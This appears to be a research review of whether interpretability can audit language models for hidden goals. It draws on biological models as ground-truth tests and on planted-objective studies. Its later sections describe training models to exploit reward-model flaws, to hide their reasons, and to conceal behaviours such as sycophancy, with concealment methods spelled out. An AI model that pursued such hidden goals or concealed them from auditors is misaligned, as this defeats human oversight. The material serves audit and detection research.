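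The test makes sense, since a wrong label should lead to bad predictions. But Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that one can often predict the answers without the label. Neuronpedia, a public library of features, stores fuzzing tests for OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The software cut the passages on which a feature fires to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. In passages where the feature doesn't fire, the marks almost never land there. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked therefore beats the language models that read the label. Chen found similar clues in other public test sets.

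| Test | Measure | Model that reads the label | Rule that ignores the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 features of GPT-2 small | Balanced accuracy | 0.838 | 0.979 (is the ninth token marked?) |
| Fuzzing, 12 features of Gemma 2 | Balanced accuracy | 0.794 | 0.981 (how many marks are there?) |
| Simulation, 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Correlation | 0.160 | 0.227 (predict activity on the first five passages) |
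| Simulation, 49 features of GPT-2 small, passages cut at random points | Correlation | 0.331 | 0.015 (best single position for all features) |

Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens were marked for fuzzing, so Chen rebuilt the marks from its code and had to infer which version was used. If the marks in the inactive passages were placed at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead could be due to chance. A rule that only counts marks doesn't depend on this inference, and it scores 0.969 on the GPT-2 features.

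This doesn't prove that the stored labels are bad. In the few test items where the giveaway and the right answer disagreed, the scorers rarely followed the giveaway. The scores ranked 49 features in a broadly similar order on the flawed passages and on clean ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. On the clean passages, the scorer in the table's last row fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features, so it was using the labels. But the absolute scores on the flawed passages are hard to interpret, because a balanced accuracy of 0.84 is little evidence for a label when a rule that never sees the label gets 0.98. Chen's remedy is to report the best such rule beside every score, as a baseline.

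Zhang and Wang point out that a rare feature's label can go untested. They imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. Test passages drawn at random from a large body of text may mention neither, and a random sample of 1,000 tokens has only about a 10% chance of including even one firing. A feature connected with a hidden goal could easily be this rare. Zhang and Wang also found that the features accounting for the largest share of a model's activity are systematically less interpretable and more likely to duplicate one another. Most evaluations miss this because they give every feature equal weight, although in the typical autoencoder the ten features that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activity on an input, and in some more than 30%.

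Fixing all of these faults would still not give an auditor enough evidence to detect hidden goals. The scores measure whether a label predicts where in a text the feature fires, so the label "deception" can earn a perfect score for a feature that fires on passages about con artists. Chen cites earlier work showing that a label can score well in simulation and still fail to describe what the unit does in the network.

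### Showing that a goal is absent

If most ordinary models have no hidden goal, most audits of them should end without a finding. How much the developer can conclude from a clean result depends on how often the audit would have missed a hidden goal.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 10% of models of some type have a hidden goal. The audit raises a false alarm on 5% of the models that have none, and it catches a fraction $c$ of the goals that exist. After a clean result, the probability that the model has a hidden goal is

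$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.10\,(1-c)}{0.10\,(1-c) + 0.90 \times 0.95}$$

If the audit catches 80% of hidden goals, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result is 0.02/0.875, or about 2.3%. If it catches only 20%, the probability is 0.08/0.935, or about 8.6%, only slightly below the 10% we started with. If it catches 5%, a clean result leaves the probability at 10%, because the audit raises the alarm equally often whether or not there is a hidden goal. To bring the probability down to one in a thousand, the audit would have to catch about 99% of hidden goals.

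Nobody can measure how often an audit catches natural hidden goals, the ones that ordinary training produces by accident. Researchers would need a collection of models that certainly have such goals, and if they could reliably assemble one, they would already have a working audit. They can measure catch rates on goals they planted themselves, but natural goals may be easier or harder to catch. Any change in a model's behaviour under examination would lower the catch rate.

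Biological tests can measure what a method misses, but only against a list that somebody wrote in advance. Recall measures misses for a single feature, and a study can also count the database entries for which it found no feature. Audits of language models could do the same for ordinary concepts, but an auditor has no list of the goals a model might have. The claim that a model has no hidden goal of any kind is also far broader than Kendiukhov's negative finding about attention links, which took several kinds of test and covered only one way of reading the network.

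### Nanda's argument that interpretability is one layer of defence

Neel Nanda, the third author of the deception-detector paper, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he rejected his earlier view that interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. The argument for that view was that examiners should look inside a model because a capable deceptive one could say whatever they want to hear, while faking its internal computation seems much harder. Nanda thinks people who argue this way judge the weaknesses of testing from outside more strictly than those of interpretability, which seem to him about as hard to overcome.

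Biology could help with some of the problems Nanda raises. Tools such as SAEs reconstruct activations with errors and miss things, and progress is hard to measure without ground truth. No biological benchmark could settle the others. Models seem to have some clean, interpretable structure and a long tail of messy special cases, and Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure. Above all, he doesn't see how anyone could prove that a model contains no circuit for deception, or how much of the model one would have to understand first. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment when it exists, but thinks that failing to find any is only weak evidence that there is none.

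A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that researchers could get round the problem if they understood 99.9% of a model, by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another commenter replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda's main objection was that nobody is close to 99.9%, but he also doubted that "understood" would mean enough, because an SAE's reconstruction can carry information missing from its labels. A further reply was that auditors don't need to prove that deception is absent, only to tell whether it is common and rising or rare and falling. This would be easier, but it assumes that partly aligned models will drift clearly one way or the other.

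Nanda would keep interpretability as one layer among several, and he stresses that the layers should fail in different ways. The earlier example, with its 10% risk of a hidden goal, shows why. Suppose two audits each catch half of all hidden goals and falsely flag 5% of models that have none. One clean result lowers the risk to about 5.5%. A second clean result lowers it to about 3% if the second audit's misses are independent of the first's, but the risk stays between 5 and 6% if both audits miss exactly the same goals. A mediocre internal method can therefore add something to good conversations with the model if it catches some goals that the conversations miss.

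Later in 2025 his team explained how it now judges methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on current models that stand in for a problem researchers expect with future ones. A proxy is good only if success on it would make researchers more confident about the future problem. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs as measured by reconstruction error and sparsity, and concluded that it had learned little from these scores. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. SAEs did prove good at revealing things that nobody had thought to look for.

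The post's main example is Anthropic's test of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Their best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda used the same case to argue for simple methods in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), and he called himself a convert to probes in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

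Finding gene boundaries in a DNA model is a poor proxy for finding a hidden goal under the proxy-task standard, since success would barely change anyone's mind about audits. Some biological evidence can still count. Researchers use SAEs on biological models mainly to find unexpected structure, which is also what Nanda's team thinks SAEs do best. Success at this gives some support for using SAEs early in an audit, to raise suspicions that the investigator then follows up by other means. It gives almost no support for concluding that a model has no hidden goal because an SAE revealed none. Nanda makes a related distinction about probes. He would be shocked if they gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data in new generations of models. Biology offers the conditions in which he thinks they might: a well-studied domain, a well-studied model and reasonable ground truth.

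### Hendrycks's argument that researchers work at the wrong level

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, recommend scaling down mechanistic interpretability research. They object to explaining a model by working upwards from its neurons and circuits. In their view, large networks are complex systems in which many weak connections together produce behaviour that can't be explained by any single part. Similarly, meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

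They also make an argument from size. A leading model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. If the paragraph captured the model's behaviour, the model could have been far smaller. An explanation short enough to be useful must therefore leave out unusual cases, and these are often the dangerous ones. This is a persuasive objection to the whole programme of reverse engineering, but a weaker one to an audit, whose question is narrower and may have a short answer. For example, "It flatters its users to get high ratings" fits in one line however large the model is. The worry about unusual cases still applies to audits, because a short summary would omit a goal that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances.

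They also cite the field's record. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but on another dataset it responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months locating the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, and the explanation weakened when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". The later Sonnet 4.5 result is hard to reconcile with such a sweeping conclusion, but it also supports their case. The method that worked manipulated a broad pattern of activity without any account of circuits, which is close to what they recommend.

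In their preferred approach, representation engineering, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. In audits, this approach faces the obstacle that Smith and colleagues described. To find the pattern for honesty, researchers need examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, and if the dishonest examples are really role-play, they will find a pattern for role-play instead. Nanda said that his pessimism about high reliability already took representation engineering into account.

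Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably find the tree of species in Evo 2 more impressive than any list of gene features, because it is a large-scale pattern spread over many numbers. They could take it as support for studying language models at that level too. The failure of attention links in cell models would fit their record of appealing explanations that failed when tested. A high F1 score for a single feature would not persuade them, because they argue that explanations of single parts don't add up to an account of how a large model behaves.

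## How far biology can check what is found inside a model

Advocates and sceptics disagree about what success in biology implies for audits, but both assume that researchers can tell a correct interpretation of a biological model from an incorrect one. That assumption is safer for some claims than for others. Researchers can quickly and easily check whether a feature matches a concept that biologists have already catalogued. Showing that the model uses the feature takes more work, and testing a claim about something new in biology requires an experiment.

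### Scoring a feature against an annotation

The usual check is an F1 score against an annotation. Suppose a genome annotation marks 1,000 positions as belonging to some element. A feature fires on 900 positions, and 800 of those are marked. Precision is 800/900, or 0.89, recall is 800/1,000, or 0.80, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.889 \times 0.800}{0.889 + 0.800} \approx 0.84$$

This score has to be judged against how common the element is. If the 1,000 marked positions lie in a stretch of 10,000, a detector that fires everywhere gets an F1 of only 0.18, so 0.84 is impressive. If the stretch is only 1,200 positions long, firing everywhere gets 0.91, which is better than the feature does. Genes fill most of a typical bacterial genome, so a feature for coding DNA can get a high F1 in bacteria without distinguishing coding from non-coding DNA very well.

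The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem, because it also takes into account the positions that the detector correctly leaves alone:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ count correct and incorrect firings, and $TN$ and $FN$ count correct and incorrect silences. Guessing scores about 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. The feature in the example has an MCC of 0.83 in the long stretch and 0.26 in the short one, although its F1 score is 0.84 in both.

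Much of the work on proteins and DNA uses a looser version of F1 from *InterPLM* (2024), in which Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on the protein model ESM-2. This version measures precision by residue but recall by domain (a functional unit of a protein), and it counts a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere inside it. Suppose the 1,000 marked positions form ten domains of 100, and a feature fires on one position in each domain and nowhere else. Its ordinary F1 is 0.02 and its domain F1 is 1. The looser score makes sense for a feature that marks only the start of a domain, but the two scores are not comparable.

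Simon and Zou used an autoencoder to find up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites. These features covered up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 single neurons per layer had a clear match, covering 15 concepts.

### Six levels of evidence

Kendiukhov's scale of evidence helps to show how much a match of this kind establishes. Its levels, numbered for reference, are:

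1. a property that researchers can decode
2. a feature with a coherent interpretation
3. information beyond simple baselines and confounders
4. an effect on the model's computation when researchers intervene
5. transfer to other data, models or species, or use as a separate tool
6. a new biological fact that a planned experiment confirms

Some researchers intervene on a feature (level 4) without first trying a simple baseline (level 3). *InterPLM* reaches level 3 by comparing its features with single neurons, and level 4 by using features to steer the proteins that ESM-2 generates.

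### Evo 2's features

Goodfire's autoencoder on Evo 2 produced features for coding sequences, the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and the RNA molecules that help build proteins. Others fire on DNA that codes for α-helices and β-sheets, two common folds in a protein chain, and on prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Goodfire compared many features with known concepts using the domain-F1 score. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, which displays the features on 100 bacterial genomes, describes many of the F1 scores as "very high". For the folds, Goodfire laid the features over a structure predicted by AlphaFold 3, so in that example it compared one model with another rather than with a laboratory measurement. These results establish level 2, a coherent interpretation.

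Other researchers have since run harder tests. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared Evo 2's features with the model's raw activations on human genome annotations. The features were more interpretable in 42 of 55 evaluations. They therefore reach level 3 for most of the concepts, but the autoencoder brought no improvement in the other 13 evaluations.

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested Evo 2's feature 19746 as a detector. The Evo 2 study had associated this feature with prophages across bacteria and related microbes. It fired cleanly on prophages in some of the benchmark's genomes, but in others it had a noisy background signal or fired on unrelated DNA. Its average MCC was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier that the researchers trained on Evo 2.

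For a feature that came out of training without labels, 0.636 is a good result. Nanda's team found the same pattern in language models, where SAEs were good at revealing things but simple probes were better at detecting them. However, the label "prophage" described the feature well in some genomes and badly in others, and the researchers could discover this only because they had many genomes with known prophages. If a language model's "deception" feature were unreliable in the same way, nobody would have the labelled cases needed to show it.

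### The family tree in Evo 2's activations

Biologists work out the family tree of bacteria by comparing genes. In GTDB, a public database, the distance between two species is the length of the branches connecting them, which is proportional to the number of mutational differences in 120 genes. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) compares these distances with Evo 2's activations for more than 2,400 species.

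The researchers gave Evo 2 random stretches of 4,000 letters from each species' genome, covering about 5% of it. If they had used the same gene from every species, similar inputs would have produced similar activations, and the match would have been trivial. They recorded the activations at layer 24 and averaged them over the second half of each stretch to get one vector per species.

They then connected each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the distance between species along these connections. The distances followed the family tree for all but the most distant pairs. They also trained a linear map into a 10-dimensional space so that the angle between two species would reflect their distance in the tree. The correlation with the true distances was 0.98, and about 0.9 for groups of related species left out of the training.

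The main objection is that similar DNA would get similar representations anyway. Random sampling stops the network from seeing the same gene in each species, but any stretch of a species' DNA still shows patterns typical of that species. Some species use more G and C than others, or use different triplets more often for the same amino acid, and close relatives tend to share these patterns. Measuring how often each combination of one to four letters occurs in a genome gives 340 numbers, and these would be similar for related species without any neural network.

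Goodfire's own data support the objection. A standard statistical model given only the frequencies of these short combinations predicted the positions in the 10-dimensional space with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore be tracking these frequencies, and its activations may reflect the family tree because related species have similar ones. A fair baseline would predict the tree directly from the 340 frequencies, and the activations would have to do better than that to reach level 3.

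The network plausibly represents species because recognising them helps it predict the next letter. A researcher could test this by shifting the activations for one species towards those for another and checking whether the predicted letters follow the second species' patterns. Without such an experiment, the result stays at level 1, or perhaps level 2.

The researchers also needed the known tree to find the 10 dimensions, because they trained the map on its distances. An auditor looking for a goal in a language model has nothing like the tree to train on, so even a complete success here would not solve the harder part of the auditor's job, which is finding the goal without such data.

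### Attention links between genes

Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* stress-tests single-cell models with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests, across four cell types and two kinds of experiment, one that silences genes and one that activates them. The main data come from a study that silenced 2,024 genes, one per cell, in more than 640,000 cells of the cancer cell line K562. The task is to predict which other genes change activity when a given gene is silenced.

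The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen gene that did change ranks above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| Predictor (K562 cells, silenced genes) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention links from layer 13 of Geneformer | 0.704 |
| Correlation between the activity of the two genes | 0.703 |
| How much the second gene's activity normally varies | 0.881 |
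| Three simple measures of the second gene, combined | 0.895 |

The simple measures do better because some genes change their activity no matter which gene is silenced. When Kendiukhov added the attention links to the three simple measures, AUROC changed by −0.0004. With 559,720 gene pairs, he would almost certainly have detected a useful gain, since the chance of detecting a gain of 0.005 was above 99%.

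In a second cell type, retinal cells, comparing attention links only with correlations would have made it look as if Geneformer had learned more than which genes rise and fall together. The attention links scored about 0.75 and the correlations 0.66. But how much a gene normally varies scored 0.87, and adding the attention links to the simple measures again brought no notable improvement.

Kendiukhov also tried ablating, or switching off, some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, which each compute their own set of links. He ranked the heads by how well their links matched known regulation and switched off the top 50. AUROC went from 0.704 to 0.701, a difference that could be due to chance. Switching off 20 random heads instead lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. He concludes that the heads that best match known regulation are less important to the model than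 random ones.

This part of the evidence may be weaker than it looks. The score before ablation, 0.704, is identical to the score of the layer-13 links. If Kendiukhov read the score from layer 13 throughout, switching off anything in a later layer could not change it, which would explain why removing all of layer 14 left it unchanged. His finding that one-at-a-time ablation can mislead is another reason for caution. The −0.0004 doesn't depend on any ablation, so the main conclusion still holds. Researchers can decode some known regulation from the attention links (level 1), but the links fail at level 3.

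### Features in cell models

A network might store information about gene regulation somewhere other than in attention. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for it using SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, which produced 82,525 and 24,527 features respectively. He described each feature by the 20 genes on which it fires most strongly, then tested whether these included more members of a known group, such as the genes for cell division, than expected by chance. Depending on the model and layer, 29% to 59% of features matched at least one entry across five databases.

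These percentages also need a baseline. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* found significant matches for about 64% of SAE features in a model called AIDO.Cell, but also for about 34% of the raw activations. Kendiukhov's overall rate for scGPT was 31%. The two studies used different models and data, so their rates can't be compared directly, but the autoencoder may contribute little to a rate around 30%.

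Intervention gave better evidence. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-labelled features in layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time, and compared how much the model's output changed for genes covered by the feature's label and for all other genes. For the median feature, the change was 2.36 times as large for the labelled genes, and for one feature it was 114.5 times as large. This is level 4 evidence, since the labels predicted which genes would be affected most. The same experiment on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, meaning no effect specific to the label. Kendiukhov suspects this is because he had to give scGPT a constant in place of each gene's real activity. The Geneformer result will not reach level 5 until someone repeats the scGPT experiment with real values.

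He then tested whether the features reflected gene regulation, using cells in which researchers had silenced one of 100 genes. At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 cases. Forty-eight of the silenced genes were regulators with targets listed in the TRRUST database, and the changing features matched the known targets for only 3 of them. That is 6%, and Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success. Training the autoencoder on cells from more tissues raised the count to 5 of 48, but the improvement may be noise, since five regulators gained a match and three lost theirs.

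He infers that the limit lies in Geneformer rather than in his method, but the data don't establish this. New training cells rule out one possible fault in the autoencoder, but another kind of tool might still find regulation in the same activations. TRRUST also covers only a fraction of real regulatory links, as he acknowledges, so some of the 45 failures may be correct readings of links missing from the database.

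An accurate account of how a network works can still be a poor guide to the cell. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov switched off features, recorded how later features responded, and compared the results with gene-silencing experiments. The predicted direction of change was right in 56.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The links between features do describe cause and effect inside the network, because he found them by intervening. The laboratory data show that these links are not much use for predicting what happens in cells, but can't show whether he traced them correctly.

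### Features that no database can check

The larger gap in the ground truth is that some features have no label at all. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off each feature in one layer of Geneformer, using 20 cells, and found about 1.39 million significant effects on later features, compared with about 52,000 in his earlier work on 30 well-labelled features. Of the 20 features with the most effects, 8 had no match in any database.

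This 40% is close to what one would expect by chance, although Kendiukhov presents it as a striking sign of bias. Of all the features he traced, 46% have no label, which would put about 9 unlabelled features in the top 20. Having a label therefore seems to be unrelated to how much a feature influences the rest of the network. Relying on the databases is still a problem, because they have no label for nearly half of the features, including many of the most influential.

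Kendiukhov concludes that most of the unlabelled features are probably not random noise, but that whether they mean anything biologically is still open. He found that 95% to 98.5% of them tend to fire together with labelled features, which could mean that they belong to the same biological processes. He warns that this is weak evidence, because each layer has only 6 to 12 groups of features that fire together, and these groups cover nearly every feature, so almost any unlabelled feature would share a group with labelled ones.

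### Choosing the reference and the control

Even where a record exists, the result of a check can depend on seemingly minor choices. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied which genes drive a model's predictions by working backwards from the output to give each input gene a share of the credit. The check worked well for recognising types of blood and brain cell. The genes with the most credit matched biologists' established lists of marker genes for each type far better than a simple ranking by activity did.

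For gene regulation, they regard reliable ground truth as generally unavailable in real experiments of this kind. So they simulated cells with 128 genes whose regulatory links they had specified, and trained scGPT with an added prediction module on the simulated data. Even with the true links known, their conclusions depended strongly on the choice of reference, baseline and null model (a version of the data or network from which the effect of interest is missing). Kendiukhov and Rezaei Jafari, two of the people who work most directly on this question, thus differ considerably on how good the ground truth is. Both are partly right, because silencing a gene reliably shows which other genes change, but not which of them the silenced gene controls directly.

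Kendiukhov (2026) measured how much the choice of null model affects the results. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, an AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about the shapes that genes form in the activations of cell models, mostly scGPT. About 27 gave a positive result under the control first chosen for them, but fewer than 15 did when the signal had to beat every control at once.

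One hypothesis was that genes form loops in the activations, as they might if the network had learned feedback between them. In lung cells, the loops were significant in 11 of 12 layers compared with a random shuffle of the activations. None of 24 tests was significant with a stricter control that kept each gene's number of neighbours and changed only which genes they were, so the shuffle alone would have appeared to support the hypothesis.

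### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Two findings went beyond what the databases contained. The first comes from Goodfire's work with Prima Mente, the company that built Pleiades. Pleiades is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and its methylation, chemical marks that influence which genes are active. Blood contains short fragments of DNA from dying cells, and a classifier built on Pleiades can use them to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to find out how the classifier does this.

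Probes showed that Pleiades represents both the methylation of a fragment and its length, but they could not show which of these the classifier relied on. So the researchers trained an SAE on the last layer and used the gradients of the classifier's output to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, and the researchers had expected methylation to dominate. Others had already used fragment length to detect cancer, but nobody had applied it systematically to Alzheimer's.

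They then built a simple classifier without Pleiades, using only fragment lengths. They had blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of them diagnosed with Alzheimer's. They computed seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome and kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the data. They tested the classifier on 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate study.

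| Information the classifier used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The independent cohort therefore only weakly supports the finding. The interval for fragment length narrowly excludes chance and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so a cohort of 25 people is too small to establish that fragment length is the better marker. The final classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients, which Goodfire reads as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that failed to generalize to new data would also score about 0.51.

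Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect the disease or another difference between the groups, such as how the samples were collected. The work reaches the edge of level 5 on Kendiukhov's scale because the researchers turned their findings into a tool that works without Pleiades. It is a candidate for level 6, but a larger study would have to confirm the result, and Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is underway.

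A confirmation would mostly be evidence about the disease. The claim closest to an audit is about the model: that the classifier built on Pleiades relies on fragment length. The patients in OPTIMA can't settle this, because fragment length could predict Alzheimer's whether or not the classifier uses it. A direct test would be to change the fragment lengths in the input, leave the methylation as it was, and check whether the diagnosis changes. This would cost far less than a clinical study and would be better evidence of whether the SAE and gradient analyses were right about the model.

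### A viral feature that exposed contaminated data

The other finding comes from *Decode-gLM*, a study of Nucleotide Transformer, a family of DNA models. SAEs trained on the models' activations produced features that matched more than 100 kinds of annotation. One feature matched the CMV enhancer, a piece of DNA from a common human virus that strongly switches on nearby genes, even though the training data were supposed to contain no viral genomes. The researchers traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases that supplied the training data. Laboratories often build the CMV enhancer into DNA constructs for experiments, which is a likely way for it to end up in another organism's published genome.

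The study includes some of the controls that this kind of work needs. Even an untrained network passes on a good deal of information about its input, so the researchers probed a version of the model with random parameters and confirmed that their features came from training. They also increased the activation of a feature for antibiotic resistance, and the model's predictions moved towards a mutation that makes bacteria resistant to a class of antibiotics. This is level 4 evidence for the resistance feature. The evidence for the viral feature is different and in some ways better, because anyone can search the databases for the sequence.

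Of the biological results, this one is closest to an audit. The SAE pointed to something nobody had been looking for that conflicted with what the developers believed about their model, and the researchers traced it to a cause in the training data. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature in a language model, and has access to its training data, would hope to follow the same steps.

Auditing a language model for a hidden goal differs from this case in two large ways. First, the researchers could name the feature because the CMV enhancer was already in a catalogue, and they knew it didn't belong because the developers had excluded viral genomes. Auditors have no catalogue of goals and no equally clear line between what belongs and what doesn't. Second, a goal can develop from a reward that favours the wrong behaviour instead of from a document that somebody forgot to remove, in which case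 there may be no single text to trace it to. The nearest equivalent in language is checking whether a model learned dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, that its developer filtered out of the training data. *Decode-gLM* is fairly direct evidence that the approach can work for that job.

A plain search of the databases for viral sequences would also have found the enhancer with much less effort, but someone would have had to think of running it. One success also doesn't show how many other contaminants the features missed. Researchers could measure that by adding foreign sequences to the training data in different amounts and counting how many the autoencoder reveals.

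## Planted objectives as a substitute for ground truth in audits

Nobody can measure how often audits catch hidden goals that arose by accident, so researchers plant goals in models and check whether auditors find them. The results are informative if the model really has the planted goal and if planted goals are about as hard to find as accidental ones. Researchers can test the first condition, but the second is much harder to test, and most of the doubts about this approach concern it.

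### How Anthropic planted a goal

During training, a network called a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. For its 2025 auditing game, Anthropic wanted a chatbot that does whatever it expects a reward model to score highly. The researchers made up 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, even one for an omelette.

The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on machine-written documents that presented these reward-model flaws as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and held out the other five as a test. The model exploited those five too, along with new flaws that the researchers introduced only at test time. The behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why the model exploited flaws it had not been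 trained to exploit, so the researchers could be fairly confident that they had planted a goal and not just a set of behaviours.

At first the model readily disclosed its objective of getting high scores, so auditors would have found it quickly. The researchers therefore also trained the model never to give the reasons for its odd behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

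### The auditing game

A red team trained the model, and four other teams investigated it without knowing how it was trained. After some open-ended investigation, the red team told each of the four about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team then had to explain that behaviour's root cause and list other bad behaviours with the same cause.

Three teams found the goal. They had a representative sample of the training data, and their breakthrough came when they found the small part that described the flaws. They could then read the full list of flaws or prompt the model for all the information it had learned about them. The fourth team didn't find the goal. It had only API access, so it could send the model prompts and read the answers but saw no training data.

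Anthropic concludes that the training data were crucial. Its account of how the winners worked supports this, but the comparison between teams is weak evidence, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from it. The losing team lacked access to the model's internals as well as the training data. It was also only one team, and others with the same access might have done better. Anthropic also warns that a real model may not have a small set of documents that fully explains what is wrong with it.

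Behavioural tests gave the auditors many clues. The model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and said it added depth of flavour. Asked to rate its own sycophancy, it answered 8.5 out of 10. When auditors started its answer as a private note about what not to mention, it sometimes continued by naming reward models. When they had it write the user's side of the conversation, the simulated user sometimes asked a question that pointed to the planted objective.

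### What the sparse autoencoder contributed

The fastest win took one researcher 90 minutes and relied on a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model text such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the features it activated. One feature activated most strongly on training documents about flaws in reward models.

The researchers first thought they had extracted something that the model represented internally but would not disclose. As a baseline, they then used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the crucial documents just as well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems with unintended behaviour, so a search engine could connect them without any information from inside the model.

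The autoencoder did better in a second test. Using the chocolate omelette recipe as a search query finds more recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include, along with those for cooking, some for reward-model flaws. Switching these features on and off also changed whether the model added the chocolate, so they were part of the cause, which a semantic search cannot establish.

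This is the best evidence from the game for white-box tools, although the researchers ran the test afterwards, when they already knew the answer. Someone who knows about the flaws will notice the right feature in a long list of cooking features more easily than an auditor who doesn't. Anthropic concluded that the work does not show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

The way the researchers planted the goal may also have helped every method. The model was trained on many documents that stated the secret plainly, and when the researchers gave it an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs revealed something about the flaws. A model that learned to chase high scores through ordinary reinforcement learning might never have been trained on a description of that behavior, so it might have no such text to reproduce and no corresponding feature.

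### AuditBench

Human auditors cannot repeat an audit once they know the planted goal, and one planted goal is too few to compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, and used an AI agent as the auditor. They started with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's open model, and trained each copy to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

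Every behaviour was planted in two ways. In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which people had observed PRISM-4 behaving that way.

Many of these models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers added concealment training. An automated attacker provoked disclosures, and a language model rewrote the answers to remove the disclosures. The milder form of concealment training taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger form, known as KTO, also taught them to avoid the original disclosures. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two strengths of concealment training gave 56 models.

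The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran this 16 times for each audited model in each of 13 configurations, which were ordinary chat alone and chat plus one of 12 tools.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
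|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
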